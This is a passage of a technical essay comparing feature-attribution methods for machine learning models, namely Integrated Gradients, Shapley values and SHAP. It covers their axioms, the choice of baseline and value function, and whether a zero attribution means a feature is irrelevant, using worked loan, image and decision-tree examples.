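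Their counterexample uses x₁x₂² again. The path first goes around the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then takes the straight line to (1, 1). The loop subtracts 1 from the attribution of x₁ and adds 1 to that of x₂, so x₁ gets −2/3 and x₂ gets 5/3. These attributions sum to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms. A monotone path is one on which no feature reverses direction. Because the output here never falls as either feature rises, neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths can produce a negative attribution.

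Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions whenever the output cannot fall as features move from their baseline values toward their input values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages, a class that still includes the Shapley value. The proof covers functions with continuous slopes, and extends to networks with ReLU or max units under a technical condition on the paths.

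Lerma and Lucas refuted the second step. Symmetry preservation constrains a path only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. A method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. The loan applicant's income and debt differ from each other at both the baseline and the input, so the axiom permits any path between those two points. Lerma and Lucas admit that their curved path is artificial, and they see no reason to give up the straight line.

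### Four repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies each of four sets of assumptions. All four sets assume that a method depends only on the function, the input and the baseline, which implies implementation invariance.

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions | Methods it compares |
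|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | Affine scale invariance | Methods that use a single monotone path |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | All baseline methods |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), and non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLU or max units | All baseline methods |
| Fixed shares for products of powers | Continuity under polynomial approximation | All baseline methods, for very smooth (analytic) functions only |

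Affine scale invariance means that attributions don't depend on a feature's units or zero point. If a lender switches from pounds to pence and adjusts the model to match, the attributions stay the same. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. When every feature differs from its baseline, one can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry preservation then applies to every pair of features and forces the path onto the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original points. But the theorem assumes a single path, which excludes the Shapley value.

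Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Proportionality is natural for investors who put money into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning, where a sum such as income plus age has no obvious meaning.

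Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of f in feature i never exceeds the slope of g in feature j, then feature i's attribution in f, divided by the change in i, must not exceed feature j's attribution in g, divided by the change in j. A feature that equals its baseline must get zero. For example, the slope of x₁x₂² in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂. The second function depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets the whole change of 1/3. Each feature changes by 1, so x₁ must also get 1/3 in the original function, and the Shapley value of 1/2 violates the axiom. Comparing slopes across features makes sense for two pixels, but it's harder to justify for income in pounds and age in years.

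The fourth theorem assumes that each feature's share of a product of powers is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. For example, x₁ gets 1/3 of x₁x₂² and 100/101 of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. The continuity assumption extends this rule to any function that such products can approximate closely enough. The theorem needs no separate axiom of completeness or linearity, but it assumes the division of credit that was in dispute.

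Demand monotonicity, a rival axiom, requires that if a function never decreases as a feature increases, increasing that feature must not lower its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that, given several shared axioms, Integrated Gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality, and the single-baseline Shapley value is the only one that also satisfies demand monotonicity. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that both results rely on a reduction to cost sharing that is false as stated, and they restored the reduction by adding a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity.

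Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity even for a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller. If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but x₂ is now smaller, so the whole output is attributed to x₂. Raising x₁ therefore lowers its attribution from 1 to 0. The Shapley value splits the output equally in both cases, so the attribution of x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one method's answer over the other's for this function is "somewhat subjective".

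For the same function, attributions can change sharply even when the output barely changes. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) both give an output of 1, but Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to x₁ in the first case and all of it to x₂ in the second. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and max units can cause this instability, and that a model whose slopes change gradually does not have it.

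By these theorems, premise 2 holds for both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, so anyone who uses either proof has to defend the axiom that separates the two methods, such as proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and they treat their distinctive axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

### The effect of a single baseline point

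All of these theorems assume that the baseline has already been chosen. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the first covering a bird and the second covering the sky, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier detects a dark bird against a bright sky by computing f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂. For a black bird against a white sky, the input is (0, 1) and the output is 1.

| Baseline | Baseline output | Attribution to the bird | Attribution to the sky |
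|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The attributions in every row satisfy completeness. With a black baseline, the bird gets zero attribution, although the output would fall to zero if the bird were white. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any feature that equals its baseline. The Shapley value with a black baseline also gives attributions of 0 and 1, so switching to it doesn't help.

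Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with an output near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". The second condition matters because tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For photographs they suggest a black image, but in the bird example a black image and a white image both have an output of zero, and neither obviously conveys absence better. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

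One remedy is to average over several baselines, though someone still has to choose them. Averaging the black and white rows gives each pixel 1/2. Lundstrom and colleagues show that suitably adjusted versions of the axioms still hold after averaging. For example, completeness now requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the average baseline output.

Hiding a feature can also be deliberate. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. The whole gap between the two scores is then attributed to features the applicant can change. This helps the applicant, but it would mislead an auditor checking for age discrimination. If the model deducts 50 points from everyone over 60, and the baseline for a 65-year-old applicant is another 65-year-old, the attribution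 to age is zero.

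## How the absence of a feature is defined

A baseline that copies the applicant's age is one of many ways to set the model's input when a feature is absent. Until the lender chooses one, v(S) is defined only for the full coalition. Premise 2 (only one method satisfies the axioms) and premise 3 (axioms stated for a game also hold for the model) both depend on that choice.

### Four value functions

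Most proposals fall into four kinds. In the formulas, the subscript s marks the features in the coalition S, r marks the rest, and E is an average.

- The single-baseline value function takes the absent values from one reference input x′: v(S) = f(xₛ, x′ᵣ).
- The marginal value function takes them from people drawn at random from the data: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)].
- The conditional value function averages only over people who share the present values: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ].
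- The causal value function averages over the values that the absent features would take if somebody set the present ones to xₛ: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "do" to distinguish setting a variable from merely observing it.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of realistic inputs. "Marginal" here describes a distribution, not a player's marginal contribution.

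*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that averaging the single-baseline attributions over many baselines from the data gives the marginal attributions.

Suppose half of the lender's past customers have an income of 40 and a debt of 10, a quarter have an income of 30 and a debt of 10, and a quarter have an income of 30 and a debt of 20. Their average score is 605. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 still scores 520.

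| Value function | v(none) | v(income) | v(debt) | v(both) | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (40, 10) | 640 | 620 | 600 | 520 | −50 | −70 |
| Marginal | 605 | 595 | 560 | 520 | −25 | −60 |
| Conditional | 605 | 570 | 520 | 520 | −17.5 | −67.5 |
| Causal, if income affects debt | 605 | 570 | 560 | 520 | −37.5 | −47.5 |

The versions differ in the v(debt) column. The marginal version combines the applicant's debt of 20 with every past customer's income. Half of those incomes are 40, but no customer has both an income of 40 and a debt of 20. The conditional version uses only the customers who owe 20, all of whom score 520. The causal version assumes that income affects debt and that nothing else affects both. Under that assumption, setting debt to 20 does not change incomes, but setting income to 30 changes debts to those of people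 who earn 30.

If the features are independent, people who share the applicant's income have the same mix of debts as everyone else, so the marginal and conditional functions are equal. The causal function also equals them if no feature affects another. If the model is also linear, a single baseline of each feature's average gives the same attributions. Income and debt are not independent, so the lender gets four different sets of attributions for the same model and applicant.

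The marginal version comes in two forms, one that draws all the absent values from the same person and one that draws each from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, where both are 1 in half the data and both are 0 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 if the two values come from the same person but 0.25 if they come from different people, so even the total to be explained changes. Drawing each value separately produces more unrealistic combinations, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the analysts in its study rated that version the clearest.

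### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi's best-known example has two features, x and y, and a model that returns y². The model doesn't use x at all.

| Probability | x | y | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If ε is tiny, the average output is about 2.5. For the input (5, 5) the output is 25, which leaves 22.5 to divide between x and y. Only one row of the data has x = 5, and y is also 5 in that row, so under the conditional value function v(x) = 25. Likewise, v(y) = 25. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes 22.5 and the other contributes nothing, so x and y get 11.25 each.

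With a single baseline of (1, 1), y gets an attribution of 24, and with the marginal version it gets 22.5. Both methods give x an attribution of 0, because changing x alone never changes y².

The conditional result does not violate the null player axiom. The model doesn't use x, but x is not a null player in the game, because adding x first raises v from 2.5 to 25. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain the apparent violation in the same way. They write that the Shapley value has the null player property for the function on coalitions, "but we certainly care about 'sensitivity for *f*'".

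A feature the model ignores can receive credit even when its correlation with a feature the model uses is imperfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional attributions for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and multiplies the second by β, the first feature's attribution is (ρ/2) × β × x₁. With a correlation of 0.8, β = 10 and x₁ = 1, the ignored feature gets 4 points.

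Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a real model. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting procedure kept three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the seven features the model ignores, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. Conditional attributions could therefore lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a prohibited feature when it doesn't.

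They calculated the conditional averages directly from the training data, which makes the method fragile. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, every non-empty coalition has the same worth, and all ten features get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this. One can average over similar patients instead, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

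Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that the conditional version violates linearity. They add the model that returns y² to a second model, which returns x. They treat y as the only player in the game for y², where it gets 22.5, and x as the only player in the game for x, where y gets nothing. Linearity would then require y to get 22.5 + 0 in the combined model, x + y². For the input (5, 5), that model returns 30, against an average of 3.5, and the conditional version gives each feature 13.25.

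However, linearity applies only to games with the same players. If x and y are players in both games, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Adding the results fails when each model is explained with only the features it uses. Someone might do this with an ensemble of decision trees, because its output is the average of its trees' outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of just two small trees.

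Demand monotonicity fails more seriously, because no change of players repairs it. Suppose a model returns 100x + y, and the data contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because every data point with y = 0 also has x = 1, so y = 0 gets part of the credit for the high output. A user who saw the two attributions would probably conclude that raising y lowers the output.

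### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their algorithm approximates it with the marginal one, as if the features were independent. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, describes the approximation's results as misleading when features are highly dependent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal function was the right concept to begin with, and they wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional one.

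They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that enter the program. An applicant's real income may affect their debt, or some third factor may affect both. Inside the program, the only causal relation runs from the inputs to the output. The lender can change the number in the income field without changing the number in the debt field. To measure the effect of the income field, one should therefore set it to 30 and leave the other fields with their usual distribution, as the marginal function does. The lender does not need to know how income and debt affect each other in the world.

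Rozenfeld also argues that the conditional approach is "fundamentally flawed" because it infers causation from correlation. With two features, conditional attribution averages the results of adding them in each order. In the loan example, adding income first gives −35 for income and −50 for debt, while adding debt first gives 0 for income and −85 for debt. Asymmetric Shapley values, which place causes before effects, would give the first result if income causes debt and the second if debt causes income. The average, −17.5 for income and −67.5 for debt, therefore combines two incompatible causal assumptions.

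This is a good objection to reading conditional attributions as causal effects. But if someone only wants to know how much each feature reveals about the score, using the correlation in both directions is appropriate.

### The case for conditional values

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on what the model does with inputs that never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a model that takes a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Computing marginal values for this model can involve combining a child's age with an adult's licence. The training data contains no such child, so nothing has constrained the model's output for that input. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical weakness of the data or the model, not of the theory of marginal values.

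Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, think the marginal approach produces plainly wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points, 1% of them outliers, with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers with perfect accuracy, and counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

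The marginal version fails here because it creates outliers. When it replaces some of a point's features with values from a random point, the mixture often breaks the correlations that the model uses to detect outliers. The model correctly classifies the mixture as an outlier, but the method treats this result as the model's output with the replaced features absent. Outlier detection is an extreme case, since the task is to recognise unrealistic combinations, but it shows that the problem can occur even when the model is perfectly accurate.

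Frye and colleagues also show that marginal attributions can differ between models that behave almost identically. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal attribution of sex was zero in the new model, but the conditional attributions were similar for both models. Two models that agree on every realistic input receive the same conditional attributions, because these are calculated using only realistic inputs.

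In the census results, the marginal attribution of zero suggests that changing only the sex field would have little effect on the new model's predictions. The conditional attribution shows that the predictions still carry information about sex, presumably through other features. It doesn't show whether that is unfair, because sex could get a non-zero conditional attribution even if the model used only legitimate features that correlate with it.

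Conditional values also have a clear meaning when a model is very accurate, because v(S) then approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Frye and colleagues tested this with survey data on drug use, in which ten yes-or-no features predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained 1,024 models, one for each coalition of features, and used the Shapley value to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results matched the conditional attributions for a single model trained on all ten features. Conditional attributions can thus show which features predict an outcome, even if the model makes little use of some of them.

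### Choosing between them

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The conditional version needs a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions, so someone has to model how the features relate, and that model can be wrong. The marginal version feeds the original model impossible inputs, and engineered features make this almost certain. Suppose the lender adds the ratio of debt to income as a third feature. With income and debt present and the ratio absent, the marginal version combines the applicant's income of 30 and debt of 20 with another customer's ratio, such as 0.25, which is impossible because 20/30 is about 0.67.

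Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version is right for some purposes. They ran one experiment for each. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

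The experiment used a logistic regression and measured risk in log odds, a scale on which the model is linear. For a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. The log odds fall by exactly this amount when the feature moves to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to perform best. The experiment illustrates why marginal values suit this purpose, but it isn't independent evidence that they would suit it for a model with interactions.

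The second experiment used real gene activity data from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. A biologist choosing genes for further tests wants to know about the ignored genes too.

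But marginal values also recovered more of the 40 genes when Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with one that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even for learning about the data, choosing a better model may be more useful than computing conditional attributions.

Chen and colleagues call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they recommend marginal values for most applications. That seems right for an auditor who wants to know how a lender's model responds to its inputs, but marginal values still have the problem of unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding models on independent underlying factors, which would make the marginal and conditional values agree, although a lender can rarely find such factors.

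### Causal value functions

Janzing and colleagues apply "do" to the fields of a computer program, whereas the causal value function applies it to people. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When education is the only feature present, the marginal version ignores that a degree helps people get promoted. The conditional version includes this effect but also shifts the person's age, because people with and without degrees differ in age. Only the causal version reflects the fact that granting somebody a degree can raise their seniority but not change their age.

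The causal version can therefore agree with either of the others, depending on how the features affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares the three versions for linear models with two features. The causal values equal the marginal ones if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if each feature affects the other. If only one feature affects the other, the causal values generally differ from both, as in the loan table.

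In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the unused feature x receives an attribution of 11.25 if x affects y, because setting x to 5 would also make y equal to 5. If y affects x, or a third factor affects both, x receives 0. An unused feature can receive causal credit, but only for its influence on a feature the model uses.

This looks like a sensible compromise, but it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. The effects of interventions must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data are enough to work them out. Identifiability can fail if an unrecorded factor affects several features. Earlier methods needed a separate formula, and often separate statistical models, for each coalition of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate every intervention.

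Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, reduce the work further by grouping coalitions that must have the same worth and evaluating each group once. For example, if education affects salary only through seniority, setting both has the same effect as setting seniority alone. The number of groups ranges from d, the number of features, to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph. The researchers also prove that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, the effects for all coalitions are too, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of more than a million.

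Neither result helps a lender who doesn't know the graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from the data with a causal discovery algorithm, discounts attributions according to the estimated strength of each causal link, and then rescales them to preserve completeness. But if the adjusted attributions differ from the Shapley values of the chosen v, the uniqueness theorem implies that they break at least one other axiom for that game. The inferred graph is also partly an assumption, because different graphs can often produce the same correlations.

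These methods also differ in what they explain. Parafita et al. and Witter et al. define v(S) as the expected value of the real outcome, such as a person's salary, instead of a model's prediction. Their attributions can describe a natural process for which no model exists, but they describe a deployed model only if its output replaces the real outcome in v(S). An auditor who reads that education "caused" part of a salary needs to know whether this describes how the employer set the salary or how the software predicted it.

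### The uniqueness that survives

Once the lender has fixed v, Shapley's theorem applies and gives a unique pair of attributions. In the loan table, these are −25 and −60 for the marginal game, and −17.5 and −67.5 for the conditional game. In the abstract of the published version of their paper, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "inapplicable" instead of "meaningless". "Inapplicable" is the better word when the result is used to claim that SHAP is the only correct way to explain a model, because that claim also requires a unique v.

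Choosing the conditional version doesn't determine the attributions either, because the distribution of the features must also be specified. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any input and any single baseline, some distribution makes the conditional attributions arbitrarily close to the single-baseline ones.

Premise 3 holds for some value functions and properties but not for others.

| Value function | Does an unused feature always get zero? | Does the model receive only realistic inputs? | What must the user supply? |
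|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | Yes | No | One reference input |
| Marginal | Yes | No | A dataset |
| Conditional | No | Yes | A distribution for every coalition |
| Causal | Only if it affects no feature that the model uses | Not always | A causal graph and data |

Two features that a model treats identically can get different attributions, even when the features are independent. Suppose that a model adds two features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for 50%. For the input (2, 2), the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the second value is further from its average and so contributes more to the unusual output, which seems the more natural reading. The game isn't symmetric, because the two features have different averages.

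The single-baseline version has the strongest claim to uniqueness based on the model f itself. Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem, as repaired by Lundstrom and colleagues, shows that it is the only method that satisfies a set of conditions stated in terms of f, including demand monotonicity and a zero for every unused feature. But the theorem takes the baseline as given, so it can't show that a single baseline is better than a distribution of baselines.

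Another approach is to state axioms for v as well. One axiom in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) requires that v not depend on a feature that affects neither the model's output nor the density of the data, which measures how common each input is. Only one value function, Joint Baseline Shapley, satisfies all of the paper's axioms. This settles the choice of v only for people who accept those axioms, and the function still needs a baseline.

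In practice, the software's default setting often determines which version is used. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, use the marginal version by default. They also offer an older option that estimates absent features from the paths that training data took through the trees. Lundberg and colleagues intended this option to approximate conditional values, but Frye and colleagues found that its results were much closer to marginal ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that this option also can't give credit to a feature that appears in none of the trees. Two auditors could therefore run the same library on the same model and report different "SHAP values" because one of them changed a setting.

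## Whether a zero attribution means that a feature does not matter

If a lender's software gives an applicant's age an attribution of zero, an auditor may conclude that age doesn't matter. That could mean that the model doesn't use age for anybody, that age can't change this applicant's prediction (though it may change other people's), or that age carries no information about who repays. The first claim implies the second, but neither implies the third, because a model can ignore a feature that predicts repayment well. A model can also use a feature that predicts nothing, such as the last digit of a phone number.

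The null player axiom doesn't establish any of these claims, because it guarantees zero for a feature whose joining never changes v(S) but doesn't rule out zero for other features. The Shapley value is an average, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, point out that Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because slopes along the path can cancel. For f(x) = x(1 − x), the output rises from 0 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so x gets zero attribution although it is the only feature.

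### A decisive feature that scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a decision tree with three features. Features 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one combination where feature 2 is 0, 7 for one where feature 2 is 1, and 0 for the other four. The outputs 4 and 7 never occur when feature 3 is 2.

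For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is 1. Feature 1 alone fixes this output, and no change to features 2 and 3 can alter it while feature 1 stays the same. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. The zero comes from four contributions:

| Features already present | v before | v after feature 1 joins | Contribution | Weight | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
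| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

Adding feature 1 to a coalition always brings v to exactly 1. This lowers v when feature 3 is absent, because the average then still includes the 7, and also the 4 if feature 2 is absent too. It raises v when feature 3 is present, because neither the 4 nor the 7 is then possible. Features 2 and 3 get all their credit from coalitions without feature 1, since they don't change v once feature 1 is present.

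The choice between marginal and conditional values makes no difference here, because the features are independent. The exact zero does depend on the numbers, and feature 1 would get −0.06 if the 7 were an 8. But examples with an exact zero are easy to construct. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a family of them with two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if the first feature is 1. Otherwise it is 1 + 2α if the second feature is 1 and 1 − 6α if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets α. Since α can be any number except zero, the second feature can have an arbitrarily large score even though it can't change the prediction here. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous outputs, so the problem isn't limited to trees.

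### Scores based on logical relevance

These researchers propose a stricter standard from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the tree, the only abductive explanation is feature 1 alone. For the refused loan applicant, it is income and debt together, because a better value of either could have led to approval.

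Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Adding a feature to a set never removes a guarantee, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel out. A feature therefore gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0 for the tree, and 1/2 each for the loan refusal. The scores also don't depend on the numbers assigned to the classes.

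Checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction takes a lot of computation, because it means ruling out that any combination of the other features' values would change the prediction. Fast methods exist for several kinds of model, but not for complex ones. For complex models, the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. A set then counts as a guarantee if no sampled input with the same values has a different prediction. This can fail badly with precise measurements. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, income alone counts as a guarantee. If the same is true of every feature, they all get equal scores, as happened with conditional values on the diabetes data. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat similar values as equal, but the user then has to decide how close the values must be.

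The corrected scores also don't show how strongly each feature affects the output. Suppose a linear model uses d features, and any change in its output counts as a different prediction. Only fixing all d features guarantees the output, so each feature gets a score of 1/d, whether its coefficient is large or tiny. Allowing a tolerance for small changes in output helps, but the user has to choose that tolerance as well.

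Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, accept that the all-or-nothing value function is coarse. In their example with three features, no change to a single feature alters the prediction, but seven changes to exactly two features do: one to features 1 and 2, four to features 1 and 3, and two to features 2 and 3. Any two features guarantee the prediction, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. They propose a finer Shapley score that credits each feature for the changes it prevents by staying fixed. The features' scores are then in the ratio 2.5 to 1.5 to 3. For decision trees, this score can be computed in polynomial time.

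Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how far the two methods' top features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. This is good evidence that the methods aren't interchangeable, but it isn't evidence that SHAP is wrong, since the two methods measure different things.

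### Whether the Shapley value promised relevance

A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley's theorem does not guarantee that attributions detect logical relevance. The Shapley value measures how much each feature moves the average output, and learning that feature 3 is 2 moves it from 1.42 to 0.5. On this view, −0.5 correctly measures the feature's effect on the average output, not its logical relevance.

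The reply is right about the theorem, but the tree is a slightly unfair example. Its outputs are class labels, and averaging 0, 1, 4 and 7 makes little sense if they are only names. People usually explain the score of one class instead. If the output is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other, the tree returns the value of feature 1, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0 and 0. Explaining a class score doesn't help with the examples where the outputs are real quantities. It also doesn't always give irrelevant features a zero, because an irrelevant feature can still affect how likely the predicted class is while the decisive feature is absent.

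The reply is less convincing as a defence of how people use SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had claimed that any effect a feature has would show up in its contribution. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) cites them for the reading that zero indicates no contribution. Someone who wanted to change the tree's output and saw scores of 0, 0.083 and −0.5 would probably start with feature 3, which can't change it. Premise 4, the step from the attributions to users' conclusions, fails here.

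*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concludes that Shapley values need not correlate at all with relevance. This is correct about what the mathematics guarantees, but constructed examples don't show how often trained models behave this way. Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. A feature can therefore count as relevant only because it changes the model's output for an impossible case, such as a child with a driving licence.

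### Which kind of irrelevance a zero can establish

Raskutti and colleagues recommend first deciding which kind of irrelevance matters, then checking whether a method's zero identifies it. They call a precise statement of irrelevance a null importance, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. A feature is functionally null if the model's output never depends on it, causally null if setting it to a new value would not change the outcome, and risk-null if the best available predictions are just as accurate without it.

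Statistically, a feature can be marginally null, meaning that it carries no information about the outcome by itself, or conditionally null, meaning that it adds no information to the other features. The two can differ even when the features are independent. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time. The position of one switch gives no information about the light, but the two positions together determine it. Each switch therefore has zero correlation with the light, although its marginal Shapley value is 1/4 when the light is on and −1/4 when it is off.

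The table combines the results of Raskutti and colleagues with the earlier ones for marginal Shapley values. LOCO is the loss of accuracy when the model doesn't use a feature.

| Method | Kind of irrelevance | Does an irrelevant feature always get zero? | Does zero always mean irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | The function doesn't use the feature | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | The output doesn't depend on the feature along the path | Yes | No |
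| Causal Shapley values | Setting the feature changes v for no coalition | Yes | No |
| SAGE | Predictions are as accurate without the feature | No | Yes, if each coalition's predictions are the best possible |
| LOCO | Predictions are as accurate without the feature | Yes | Yes |

SAGE uses the Shapley value to divide predictive accuracy among features. Unlike in the other Shapley methods, a feature's contributions can't cancel, because more information never makes the best possible predictions worse. A zero is therefore informative. But a feature that the full model could do without may still get credit. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which feature 1 affects feature 2, feature 2 affects feature 3, and feature 3 affects the outcome, with independent noise at each step. Feature 1 adds nothing once feature 3 is known. If feature 1 and each noise term have a variance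 of 1, the features together explain 3 units of the outcome's variance. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, so feature 1 gets a ninth of the credit. In the researchers' simulations of such chains, SAGE assigned more credit to the unneeded features than any other method did.

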